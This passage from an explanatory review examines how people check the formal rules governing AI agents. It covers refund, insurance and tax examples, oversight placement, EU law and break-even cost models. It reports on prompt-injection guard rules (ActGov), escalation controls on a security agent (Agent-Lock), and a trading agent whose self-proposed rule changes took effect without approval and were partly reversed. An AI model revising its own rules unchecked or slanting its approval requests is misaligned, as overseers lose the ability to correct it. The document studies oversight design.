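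To test PolicySummarizer, Vatsa and colleagues recruited 41 people, including graduate students and current and former software engineers. On average, they reported moderate experience with AWS and its access policies. Everyone first answered four questions using the raw policies, which are written in a data format called JSON, and then answered the same questions using the tool.

| Question | Right with the raw policy | Right with the summary |
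|---|---|---|
| What does this overly broad policy allow? | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Name something it allows outside the reports folder | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
| What does the revised policy newly allow? | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
| What does the revised policy no longer allow? | 16 of 41 | 38 of 41 |

The increase on the last question, from 39% to 93%, is the largest in the study. The original and revised policies looked different but allowed exactly the same requests, so the right answer to both questions about the revision was "nothing". Most people reading the raw policies reported changes that weren't there. So the increase does not measure how well people find faults, though Vatsa and colleagues describe it that way in their conclusion. They also acknowledge that a program that only tests whether two policies are equivalent could have answered these questions.

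The overly broad policy is better evidence of how well people can review an agent's rules, because a reviewer needs to catch rules that permit too much. It contained several narrow statements and one that gave access to every storage folder. With the raw text, 16 of the 41 people failed to describe its full reach, and with the summary nobody failed.

Everyone used the tool second, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the same policies twice. Vatsa and colleagues estimated this effect from the question about the reports folder, where the number of people who answered wrongly fell from 12 to six. If practice caused that entire gain and helped equally on the other questions, it would raise the last score from 16 to about 28 or 29, well below the 38 observed. It is hard to verify that practice helps equally on every question, but practice alone probably doesn't explain the result.

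The study still did not test a complete review, because participants described what a policy allowed but did not have to decide whether it matched a written document. For the shop, a similar summary might read "refunds for unopened goods on days 0 to 29". That would make the missing thirtieth day much easier to see, but the reviewer would have to remember or look up the shop's written policy.

### English templates, warnings and generated cases

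Amazon offers several aids for reviewing the formal policies in its Automated Reasoning checks. Reviewers need such help because formal policies can contain many rules. In one test by An and colleagues, a 274-page document became 1,467 rules. At one minute per rule, a reviewer would need more than 24 hours to read them once.

People who don't know the formal language can read the rules in structured English. The product fills in fixed templates such as "if ... then ..." instead of asking a language model to paraphrase, so the English can't add a condition that isn't in the rule. But Siu and colleagues found no significant gain from English in their harder task. A template would also translate the faulty refund rule accurately, as "if the item is unopened and the number of days is less than 30", so the reader would still have to notice the missing day.

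The product also warns about contradictory rules, unused terms and groups of rules unconnected to the rest. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) reports an experiment in which a program running such checks found every planted structural fault, however many rules there were. Language models that reviewed code and prompts found an unreachable rule in only two or three of ten examples with 64 rules. Such a warning could alert the shop to its conflict over December orders. It would not reveal Days(x) < 30 if the refusal rule matched, because the two rules would be consistent.

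Test cases generated by the solver are the most promising aid for finding faults of meaning. The solver produces a situation and the verdict that the stored rules give, for example "an unopened item returned on day 30 gets no refund". The reviewer only has to decide whether the shop wants that verdict. If it doesn't, the fault must be in the rules. When a person writes a test in ordinary English, a language model has to encode it first, so a wrong verdict could come from the encoding instead.

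Hurley and colleagues similarly suggest that programs might show reviewers edge cases automatically. People who invent their own examples can easily stop at those that confirm the rule, such as a kettle returned on day 12. But generated cases can only use the stored vocabulary. If the shop's rules have no term for the order date, the solver can't produce a case about a December order. It can only produce one like "an unopened item returned on day 45 gets no refund", which most reviewers would approve.

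An and colleagues report no experiment that measures how much each aid helps. Their Ryanair case study had no comparison with someone who revised the rules without the aids.

Language models can also pick out suspicious rules for people to examine. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model checked whether each source sentence supported its rule. It found 94.6% of 650 errors the researchers had inserted, and wrongly flagged 4.5% of 691 correct rules. In one kind of error, the rule covered a whole "patient record" when the sentence mentioned only the "patient MID". The model also gave a one-line reason for each flag. For 81% of the errors it found, the reason included both the wrong item and the right one.

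At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 rules were faulty, a reviewer would have about 90 flagged rules to examine instead of all 1,000, and roughly half of those flagged would be faulty. About three faulty rules would go unflagged, though the number might be higher in practice, since real mistakes may be subtler than inserted ones. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) compared models with three human annotators on a related task and also concluded that models can screen specifications for human review but shouldn't make the final decision.

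### The paradox of the complete specification

Vatsa and colleagues also present an argument, the "Verifiable Synthesis Paradox", that if right limits every method of checking a model's translation. They argue that if an administrator can give a complete and unambiguous specification, existing tools can compile it directly, so nobody needs a language model. If the specification is ambiguous, there is no correct answer to check the model's reading against.

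Vatsa and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on 587 access policies. A model explained each policy in English, then rebuilt the policy from that explanation alone, and a solver tested whether the two policies were equivalent. Most of the reasoning models succeeded 86.4% to 93.7% of the time, but one succeeded only 36.0% of the time. Models without reasoning succeeded 15.4% to 45.8% of the time. They argue that ambiguity can't explain the failures, because each model worked from its own explanation. But the explanation may have been vague or incomplete. The best of these models, Grok 3, is well over a year old.

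A language model can still be useful when the specification is complete, because a specification can be clear without being formal. A clerk can apply the rule "We refund unopened goods returned no more than 30 days after delivery, and nothing else", but a solver can't read it. A language model can save the shop the work of translating it. Because the rule is clear, a reviewer can tell whether the translation is right.

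The claim about ambiguous specifications is stronger. An and colleagues found examples in Ryanair's policy. It offers a possible refund when a flight's departure is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight can claim one. It also leaves open what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. Comparing formulas with the text can't settle these points, but the airline can, and people can then check the rule against its decision. Most of the policy may also be clear enough to check despite a few ambiguous sentences.

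The paradox therefore holds only when the checker has an ambiguous text and cannot question someone who knows what the policy should do. PolicySummarizer itself depends on such a person, because it shows administrators what a policy permits and relies on them to recognise whether they wanted it.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use this ability to write specifications without the user ever reading a formula. The program keeps every formula, up to a certain size, that fits the user's answers so far. It then finds a sequence of events that one of these formulas accepts and another rejects, and asks the user whether that sequence is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one formula. In the refund policy example, if the candidates were Days(x) < 30 and Days(x) ≤ 30, a program using this method would ask about day 30.

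In tests, the program found all 36 target formulas when it compared all the remaining candidates. It started with ten labelled sequences and needed 6.2 more answers on average, or 2.5 when the setting restricted which events could occur. But the answers came from another program standing in for the user, which always labelled the sequences correctly. A real shop owner might make mistakes, or might never have decided what to do about a particular case. The questions, like the solver's test cases, can cover only what the vocabulary can express.

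## Where designers place the human

People check formal rules imperfectly, so it matters when a designer asks for their judgement and what the designer shows them. Checks at different points expose different errors. A shop owner, for example, could read the refund rules once before launch, approve each later change, decide the doubtful requests, approve every payment, or review the month's decisions afterwards.

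| When a person acts | What the person sees | What the person can catch | What passes | Cost in autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, when the rules are written | The policy and its formal rules | Wrong, missing or conflicting rules | Gaps in the policy, false facts in later cases | Preparation labour |
| At each rule change | The old and new rules | Harmful changes | Old faults, false facts | A delay before each change |
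| On flagged cases | One case and the reason for the flag | False or missing facts, and rule faults that the case exposes | Errors that trigger no flag | The flagged share of cases |
| Before each consequential action | The proposed action | Actions that are wrong in context | Legitimate actions the agent never proposes | A wait before every such action |
| Afterwards, in an audit | Past decisions and their results | Errors that no earlier check noticed | Errors outside the sample, harm already done | None at run time |

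### One check before launch

A person can check the rules once and then leave the agent alone. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) try to shorten that check in *interwhen*. A language model turns the written policy into a formal specification in the proof assistant Lean. The model then writes a small program to test each rule, and a proof that the program always agrees with the specification. Lean verifies the proofs, so the reviewer doesn't have to read the programs and only has to confirm that the specification matches the policy and that its rules don't conflict.

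One retail rule requires the refund for a cancelled order to go to the original payment source. Before the agent cancels an order, a program compares that source with the account the agent proposes to refund. If they differ, the program blocks the cancellation and returns the reason to the agent. The agent gets up to five attempts to correct a mistake.

Bhat and colleagues tested the method on 114 telecom customer-service tasks with Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model. The agent scored 32.17% on its own, 83.77% with the Lean-proved programs and 87.70% with Python programs that people had validated by hand. With proofs in place of manual code checking, the agent scored about four points lower. The comparison doesn't show how reliably people check the specification itself.

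The same experiment contained an error that this check can't catch. Programs based on the written policy alone raised the score only to 42.11%. It rose to 71.10% when Bhat and colleagues added rules they had found by studying a few of the agent's runs, and to 87.70% with further checks drawn from each user's request. In one case the policy allowed a data top-up of at most 2 GB, but the task required exactly 2 GB. A reviewer comparing the specification with the policy would rightly approve "at most 2 GB". She would notice the problem only if she knew what the company wanted or saw the agent fail.

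She also can't check facts that don't exist yet. Bhat and colleagues found no errors in the facts their system extracted from 14,600 tool calls, but a tool call already lists its arguments. Deciding from a customer's message whether a kettle is unopened is much harder.

### Approving each change to the rules

Policies change and agents acquire new tools, so somebody has to decide which new rules take effect. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, have a solver examine the rules before an administrator does. Their rules guard an agent against prompt injection. A language model proposes the rules from descriptions of the tools, ordinary tasks and recorded attacks. The designers separately write safety assertions, such as a ban on outbound actions prompted by untrusted text. For each assertion, Z3 looks for facts r and a verdict v that satisfy

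> Rules(r, v) ∧ ¬Assertion(r, v)

Any solution Z3 finds is a case where the rules allow something the assertion forbids. The model uses it as a counterexample to revise the rules. When Z3 finds no more solutions, administrators review the rules and the system freezes them for use.

This division of labour is sensible because people are bad at working out what many rules permit together. The administrator still has to judge whether the assertions cover every serious danger. They also have to judge whether the rules are too strict, because assertions that only forbid things can't show that. When the researchers applied rules built for the AgentDojo benchmark to AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, no attack succeeded. But the agent completed only 10% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under rules built for AgentDyn.

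The ActGov experiments don't show how much the administrator contributed. The agent completed 60.0% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks with human review and 53.3% in the best run without it, a difference of four tasks out of 60. The reviewed rules also came from a different language model, which had twice as many rounds of revision and more training data.

Administrators can also test a rule change on old cases. Addington recommends this in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* for agents that respond to attacks on computer networks in a security operations centre (SOC). A colleague reviews each proposed rule, and the team replays archived cases under the new rules before releasing them. Emergency rules can take effect without waiting for these checks, but they expire automatically and get a review afterwards. In the refund shop, replaying last December's orders would reveal the conflict between the new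 December rule and the old refusal rule. Replaying old cases can't show how a change would affect situations that have never occurred.

### A trading agent that revised its own rules

Reviewing changes takes more work when the agent proposes them. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that reviewed its day each night and suggested new trading rules. For two and a half weeks, Zhang, who operated the agent, approved or rejected every suggestion. For the next five weeks, the suggestions took effect without approval.

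AllPath traded on a paper account, which uses live market prices but no real money. Each trading strategy is a file with a plain-language argument for the investment and a list of rules, such as selling everything if the price falls below $170. Ordinary code tests the rules against current prices. After the market closes, a language model can propose a new version of the file. The code accepts it only if nobody has changed the file in the meantime, the version number has increased, and the new version changes only the argument and the rules. The agent therefore can't give itself permission to trade without approval or stop monitoring a strategy. Because the agent writes the rules instead of translating them from a policy, the reviewer has to judge whether they are wise.

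During the approval period, from 11 to 27 August 2026, the agent made six proposals. Zhang approved four, including one that repaired a serious fault. The rules for buying more of a stock were supposed to stop purchases once the stock made up 12% of the portfolio. They checked whether this figure was below 12, but the system recorded percentages as fractions, such as 0.2 for 20%, so the condition was always true and the limit never applied.

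Zhang vetoed the other two proposals, although both had passed every automatic check. The agent had planned to buy shares in two chip companies after a fall in price, but the shares had risen, so it proposed buying nearer the current price. Zhang believed that chip shares move in cycles and preferred to wait. The automatic checks tested the file's format and permissions, so they could not settle that disagreement.

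From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, the agent made 56 revisions without approval, and the automatic checks rejected none. Of these, 24 concerned a second account that mirrored Zhang's real investments but never placed orders. The agent added 19 rules, and Zhang later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Four of those removals were of the same exit rule, which the agent had added to four strategies on one night. Zhang and Li warn that a removal doesn't prove a rule was wrong, since an operator may restructure a strategy for other reasons. The agent also edited 67 conditions in existing rules, and none returned to its earlier value.

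Approval had taken a median of 8.8 hours and, in one case over a weekend, more than three days. Without it, changes took effect within about two minutes, but some rules could influence trading for a week or more before Zhang removed them. A separate safeguard would have restored the approval requirement after a large loss, but it never triggered, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

The experiment covers one deployment with one operator, who is also the paper's first author. Zhang recorded the reasons for the vetoes weeks after making them. The market changed between the two periods, and losing pretend money may not make an operator as careful as losing real money would. Zhang and Li don't claim that either arrangement was safer. The experiment does show that a person can object to a rule for reasons that no automatic check in the system represents, and that removing the approval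 step can postpone the objection instead of ending it.

### Deciding the cases that the system flags

Designers who can't afford human review of every case can have the system choose which cases to send to a person. The trigger determines which errors people see. Peer and Stabinger let an insurer call in a reviewer whenever a proof depends on a sensitive predicate, such as one for serious injury. The reviewer can then correct a false record of an injury before the insurer pays. But if the model misses a real injury that would have entitled the claimant to money, the solver finds no proof, so nothing triggers a review and the insurer refuses the claim without a person seeing it. To catch that error, the insurer would have to send some refusals to a reviewer too.

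Uncertainty about the translation can also trigger a request to the user. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates robot commands from ordinary English into linear temporal logic. It builds each formula one symbol at a time, querying a language model several times for each symbol. Given "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", the model might choose the red box in 75% of its valid answers and a green bottle in the other 25%. The system keeps every answer whose frequency reaches a threshold. If only one remains, the translation continues. If several remain, a second model goes through the same process, and the system keeps the answers on which both models agree. The user chooses only if more than one answer is still left.

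The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses cases with known answers to guarantee a success rate on new ones. For each of 200 commands with known correct formulas, the researchers found the lowest frequency that either model gave to a correct symbol at any step. For a 99% target, they set the threshold low enough that at least 199 of the 200 commands kept every correct symbol. A new command from the same source will then keep all its correct symbols at least 99% of the time, on average over possible sets of 200 commands.

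At this target, the system translated 99.24% of test commands correctly and needed the user's help with 4% of them. Without the second model, it needed help with 36.5%. The second model therefore removed most of the interruptions with no apparent loss of accuracy, though each of the ten test runs contained only 20 new commands.

The guarantee also assumes that users always pick the right symbol when the system offers it. People often misread temporal logic, so a real user might pick the wrong one. Some commands are also ambiguous. Sundarsingh and colleagues give the example of a command that tells a robot to avoid one region until it reaches a certain street "while" delivering an object. Two formulas fit this command, and the researchers counted only their intended one as correct. If a user reads the command differently from the people who prepared the 200 examples, the guarantee no longer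 holds for that user.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, apply conformal prediction to whole formulas, which their system either accepts or withholds. It gives each translation a suspicion score based on two tests: whether five translations of the command agree, and whether the formula still matches the command when a model translates it back into English. The designer sets a risk budget α. The system then uses the loosest threshold for which

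> (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of examples with known answers, and k is the number of wrong translations among them that the threshold would accept. With 600 examples and a budget of 10%, the threshold can accept at most 59 wrong translations.

This budget limits the share of all commands, not just the ones it accepts, that the system accepts and gets wrong, so the system can meet it by abstaining, as with the soundness score for Amazon's product. At a 10% budget, the system accepted 34.7% of translations into signal temporal logic. If it used the whole budget, 29% of those would be wrong (10 divided by 34.7). With a more accurate translator for SpaTiaL, a logic that also describes where objects are, it accepted 88.9%, and at most about 11% of those would be wrong. For linear temporal logic, more than half the translations were wrong and no threshold met the budget, so the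 system accepted nothing, which would leave every command to a person.

Flags based on disagreement also miss errors that a model makes consistently. When the repeated translations into signal temporal logic agreed, 37.5% were still wrong. Wang and colleagues found that translating the formula back into English helped identify these errors, but only somewhat better than chance.

### Approving each consequential action

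When an action is hard to undo, a designer may prefer to ask a person every time. The burden on that person depends mainly on which actions count as consequential. Addington's system, Agent-Lock, uses fixed rules to allow, block or escalate whatever a security agent proposes. It allows low-risk, reversible steps without asking a person. It blocks any attempt to shut down or isolate the most critical machines, and treats a machine missing from its records as critical. Ambiguous or high-impact actions go to an analyst. A burst of more than three medium-risk actions within a minute also goes to an analyst, because several minor changes can together do major damage.

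The analyst receives a structured request that names the action, its target, the evidence and a plan for undoing it. She can reject an action that the rules would permit but that makes no sense in the circumstances. However, the agent's language model writes the request, including the risk level and the undo plan, so an analyst who trusts those entries is partly trusting the agent she is supposed to check. AllPath gives its reviewer more independent information. When a trading rule proposes an order, code adds the current price, the change since the rule was triggered and whether the market is open.

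Like a tool-call check, an approval request can't reveal an action that the agent should have proposed but didn't.

Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 synthetic incidents. The unchecked agent, which used GPT-4, dealt correctly with 98% of real threats, and the checked agent with 94%. Agent-Lock wrongly blocked the other 6%. But it also cut harmful or incorrect actions to zero, from 14% on harmless anomalies and 22% on incidents designed to mislead the agent. Addington lists analysts' workload as something to measure but gives no escalation rate, so the test doesn't show how much work the agent did on its own, even though autonomy was the reason for letting low-risk steps run.

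People may stop reading approval requests when too many arrive, a problem known as approval fatigue. Addington cites industry reports that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day.

AllPath provides a few recent figures on how often a person approves an agent's requests. Zhang approved 11 of 12 stock orders. During the five weeks when nightly revisions didn't need approval, changes proposed through the chat window still did. Of those 57 proposals, Zhang approved 53 and rejected one, and newer proposals replaced the other three. The chat proposals came out of Zhang's own conversations with the agent, so many were probably changes Zhang wanted, which explains the 98% approval rate among the 54 decided proposals better than fatigue does. When the agent had made proposals on its own initiative in August, Zhang had rejected two of six. These small numbers come from an unusually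 attentive operator, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users who receive dozens of requests a day.

An approval rate can still limit how many errors a reviewer catches. Suppose the shop's clerk approves 98 of every 100 proposed payments and rejects two. If ten of the 100 are wrong, she catches at most two of those ten. If only one is wrong, she could be catching every error. The shop therefore needs an independent estimate of how often the agent's proposals are wrong before it can tell whether the clerk is careless or the agent is good.

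### Looking back at past decisions

An audit can find errors that no flag or approval request would reveal. In the refund shop, the clerk could discover that the December customer was wrongly refused only by checking decisions that the system treated as final.

The number of decisions she has to examine depends on how common errors are. In a month when the rules settle 700 requests and get 14 of them wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 65% chance of containing at least one error, and a sample of 150 has about a 97% chance. Finding the error also requires her to compare each decision with the written policy and recognise the mistake. If she compares the decisions only with the stored rules, they will all look correct.

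Zhang found some of AllPath's worst faults by hand after they had passed every automatic check. Four strategies had the status "draft" for days, so the system wasn't monitoring them and their automatic instructions to sell if the price fell were inactive, but every screen showed them as normal. Another time, the broker's computer returned a success message without an order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and used up five single-use rules on trades that never happened. Both faults were in the link between the records and the world, so a better solver would not have fixed them. Zhang changed the screens to mark unmonitored strategies and made the software treat a missing order number as an error.

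Good records make human review easier. Agent-Lock logs every verdict and the version of the rules in force. Addington argues that with this log, people investigating an accident can ask whether the policy was correct instead of why the AI failed. The auditor would still have to check the recorded facts.

The main weakness of an audit is that the harm may already have happened. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025) therefore argue in *AUDAGENT* that logs read afterwards are not enough to protect private data. Their tool audits an agent while it runs, comparing its use of personal data with a formal version of the company's privacy policy. It shows the user each data flow and highlights any violation. If the agent sends an email address to Gmail, for example, the tool records what kind of data it was, whether the user supplied it directly, who received it and how long the agent has kept it. It can also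 block the use of highly sensitive data, such as US social security numbers.

AudAgent has no expert check the formal policy. Several language models translate the document independently, and the tool keeps the elements that enough of them include. If M models are each right with probability p, and m of them include an element, the probability that it belongs in the policy is

> 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^(2m − M))

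If three of four models vote that an element belongs, and each model is right 80% of the time, the probability that it belongs is 94%. The formula assumes that the models make independent errors and that an element is equally likely to belong or not before the vote. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that independence is an idealisation, since models often share training data. If an ambiguous clause misleads all four in the same way, the vote will be unanimous and wrong, and the user will see no violation.

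Privacy policies describe purposes so vaguely that the tool records only whether a piece of data was relevant to the task, and it counts data as relevant if the agent uses it again. An agent that reuses an address for something the user never wanted would pass that part of the audit, though the tool might still flag the recipient.

### What European law requires

For some decisions, the law limits the designer's choice. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention,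 give their side and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data, which many insurance claims contain.

The refusal of a large insurance claim would probably fall under Article 22, but the refusal of a refund for a kettle is less obvious. Checking the rules before launch does not by itself take a decision outside the article, because nobody considers the individual case. Nor does adding a clerk who approves everything, because guidance from European data protection authorities requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The right to contest a decision also lets customers start a human review. A customer refused a refund on the thirtieth day could bring the faulty rule to a person's attention even though the system had not flagged any uncertainty.

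Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits, or risk and prices in life and health insurance. Ordinary refunds and travel claims are not on that list. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

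Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a designer could place human oversight at several points, if these suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

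## When expert checking is worth its cost

Where the law makes expert checking optional, designers have to decide whether it is worth paying for. They can count the expert's hours more easily than they can tell whether the checking makes the agent more or less autonomous.

### Three views of what checking does to autonomy

One view is that checking reduces an agent's autonomy, because people have to work on the rules before launch and a cautious system then keeps referring doubtful cases to them. If so, agents with more checks will need more human time in total and decide fewer cases unattended.

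Another view is that checking the rules lets an agent act more autonomously. People who hold this view assume that no sensible operator lets an agent run alone on rules that nobody has examined, so someone must check either the rules once or every case. They also assume that experts can find the faults with reasonable effort. Peer and Stabinger believe this because they consider first-order logic easy for experts to verify and correct. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) add an economic argument for their company's rule engine, which is that a team writes the rules once and can then use them for any number of decisions. On this view, human time per case should fall as the number of cases grows.

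A more sceptical view is that checking only moves work from the clerks who handled cases to the people who maintain the rules, because policies keep changing. If so, total hours should stay roughly level after the agent takes over, and depend more on how often the policy changes than on how many cases arrive.

Each view could be right about a different agent. A simple cost model shows what decides between them.

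### How many cases repay a check

Suppose that checking the rules costs K, a wrong decision costs L on average, and checking cuts the error rate from e₀ to e₁. Over n cases, errors cost n × e₀ × L without the check. With it, the total is K + n × e₁ × L. The two are equal when

> n = K / ((e₀ − e₁) L)

and the check pays for itself after that many cases.

In the insurance experiment, expert corrections cut the error rate on travel claims by 14.23 percentage points. If the check cost $20,000 and each wrong decision cost $200, the check would save 0.1423 × $200 = $28.46 per claim and pay for itself after about 703 claims. Both dollar amounts are invented to illustrate the formula, so the result is not an estimate for any real insurer.

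The break-even point changes quickly with the inputs. If the automatic rules had been better and the check had gained only two points, the insurer would need 5,000 claims to break even. In the refund shop, if a fault affects 1% of requests and each mistake costs $40, repairing it saves an average of 40 cents per request. A $20,000 check would then take 50,000 requests, or more than four years of business, to pay for itself. If the check instead took sixty hours of an expert's time at $50 an hour, it would cost $3,000 and pay for itself in about seven and a half months.

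L also depends on whose losses the designer counts. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $200 claim keeps the $200 unless the claimant disputes the refusal. If the insurer counts only its own money, it will pay an expert to look for missing exclusions but have little reason to look for missing grounds for payment, which its customers would rather the expert looked for.

### Adding rule changes and referrals

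Two further costs matter in practice. Suppose that policy changes force the insurer to repeat a fraction r of the check every year, and that it handles N claims a year. Suppose also that the share of claims passed to a person changes from d₀ to d₁, and that each of these referrals costs h. The saving per claim becomes

> s = (e₀ − e₁) L − rK / N + (d₀ − d₁) h

where the error rates now count only the mistakes that remain after people have decided the referred claims. The check pays for itself after K / s claims if s is positive, and never if it isn't. The table keeps the earlier figures and sets h at $50, which is also invented.

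| Situation | Saving per claim | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| No rule changes, same referrals | $28.46 | 703 |
| Half the check repeated yearly, 1,000 claims a year | $18.46 | 1,083 |
| The same, with referrals up by 20 points | $8.46 | 2,364 |
| The same, with referrals down by 20 points | $28.46 | 703 |
| Half the check repeated yearly, 300 claims a year, same referrals | −$4.87 | Never |

The three views differ on the terms of this formula. Checking reduces the agent's autonomy if it leads to more referrals and increases it if it leads to fewer. If repeating the checks each year takes as much labour as they save, checking only moves the labour elsewhere.

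Expert checking tends to reduce referrals when it repairs rules, as it did for Ryanair's refund policy, but increases them when it adds triggers for review.

The case for checking is stronger still if the insurer would otherwise have a clerk decide every claim. Suppose that checked rules let the insurer refer only 10% of claims, saving 90% of h, or $45 per claim. An operator can profit from such rules even if they decide worse than its staff did. If the rules are wrong ten percentage points more often than the clerk, which costs $20 per claim, the insurer still gains $25 per claim and recovers its $20,000 after 800 claims, ignoring rule changes.

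### What tax errors and deferrals cost

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) puts prices on errors and on referrals to a tax professional. The study compared three methods on 100 invented cases that ask how much federal tax a person owes under nine lightly edited sections of US law. In the first, a language model calculated the tax directly from the text of the law. In the second, the model translated the law and the case into a Prolog program that calculated the tax. In the third, people had already written the law in Prolog, and the model translated only the case, with five similar translated cases as examples. If the program failed to run within ten seconds, the system deferred to a tax professional.

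They then estimated what each answer would cost a service that paid for its own mistakes:

- If the answer is too high, the service pays the whole excess.
- If it is too low by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the true tax, the service pays a penalty of 20% of the shortfall.
- Smaller shortfalls cost nothing.
- Each deferral costs $270, the average amount that Americans spend on filing their taxes.

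| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Deferred | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct calculation | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, its own Prolog rules | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5, human-written rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| The same, if two runs agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| GPT-4.1, human-written rules | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| The same, if two runs agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |

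GPT-5 calculated most of the taxes correctly on its own, yet using it would have cost slightly more than sending every case to a professional at $270. When it wrote its own rules it was right less often, but the cost more than halved because many doubtful cases went to a professional. (The uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for direct calculation is $288 either way.)

The effect of requiring two runs to agree is more surprising. It reduced GPT-4.1's average cost by more than $200 but almost doubled GPT-5's. Subtracting $270 for each deferral explains why. GPT-4.1's eight errors cost about $23,400 in total, and the five that remained after the second run cost about $230. Nine extra deferrals, at $2,430, were a bargain. GPT-5's nine errors had cost only about $230 to begin with, and the six that remained cost the same. The second run apparently caught three errors that carried no penalty,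 and the service paid for five more deferrals to do so. A designer who counted errors would have added the second run in both cases. (In their text, Jurayj and colleagues credit the $15.78 to the version with two agreeing runs, but their table gives it to the single run.)

The study leaves out K, the cost of writing the rules. The cheapest system without human-written rules used OpenAI's o3 and cost $47.43 per case. GPT-5 with human-written rules cost $31.65 less per case. If experts charged a hypothetical $100,000 to write the rules, the savings would cover their fee after about 3,160 returns, assuming the law didn't change in the meantime. A national tax service would easily process that many, but a small accounting firm might take years.

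This test probably overstates the accuracy of the human-written rules, because the same Prolog code produced the official answers and so could not be wrong on it. Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who created the cases, warned in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) that writing such code requires domain experts and that small mistakes can cause catastrophic failure.

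### XCON and the cost of keeping rules current

The makers of expert systems called the expense of K the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. It was difficult to turn what experts know into formal rules and to keep those rules up to date. The best-known of these systems is XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' requirements for its VAX computers into complete specifications. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page.

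Soloway et al. (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but changing it had become so difficult that DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it.

XCON supports part of the sceptical view, since the work of maintaining its rules never ended. But it also appears to have saved DEC more than it cost. If the $25 million does not already allow for maintenance, DEC had a net saving as long as changing a rule cost less than about $8,000 on average. Spread over 80,000 orders, even a very large yearly repair bill was modest per order. A business with equally changeable rules but only a few hundred unusual cases a year would have had to spread that bill over far fewer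 cases.

LIMSWiki's *Expert system* describes how software companies once tried to ease the bottleneck with personal computer tools meant to let experts and end users build these systems themselves. Language models go much further because they can draft the rules from the policy, but an expert still has to find the errors in the draft. Automatic checks may eventually reduce this work as well. *FOL-Proof* compares a model's formula with one that an ordinary program derives from the grammar of the sentence. When used as a filter before a solver, it let through only problems that the system then answered correctly. But its tests used logic benchmarks, whose sentences are much simpler than those of an insurance policy.

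### Whether stronger models make the reasoner unnecessary

The break-even calculation compared checked rules with unchecked ones, but an insurer could also drop the reasoner and give the policy to a better language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, deciding the travel claims alone, scored 10.67 points lower than the corrected rules. Compared with using that model, the hypothetical $20,000 check would break even after about 940 claims. It would take about 4,600 claims if the model were right 85% of the time, and at 88% the check would never pay for itself on accuracy alone.

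Tax is again a good test because people have already written the rules. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on the cases that Jurayj and colleagues had used. With human-written Prolog rules, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 10.42% to 82.30%, while GPT-5.1's rose only from 82.29% to 83.33%, apparently a difference of one question. Gemini 3 Pro still gained about six points. On a second set of questions, which asked whether a statement about a case was true under the law, all twelve models did better without Prolog.

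These scores partly reflect memorization. The cases have been public since 2020, and Gemini 3 Pro could usually pick out their original wording from close paraphrases. Kordjamshidi and colleagues therefore changed the amounts in the law and in the cases. On the true-or-false questions that involve arithmetic, GPT-5's accuracy when answering directly fell from 98% to 73%, but with Prolog it stayed at 95%. On the tax calculations, the difference was smaller and less consistent. GPT-5.1 lost 16 points when answering directly and six with Prolog, while Gemini 3 Pro lost about the same either way.

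The comparison favors Prolog more than real use would, because it leaves out the cost of maintaining the rules. When the researchers changed the law, they updated the Prolog rules to match and checked the result by hand. DEC had to pay for that kind of maintenance. A model that reads the policy needs only the new text.

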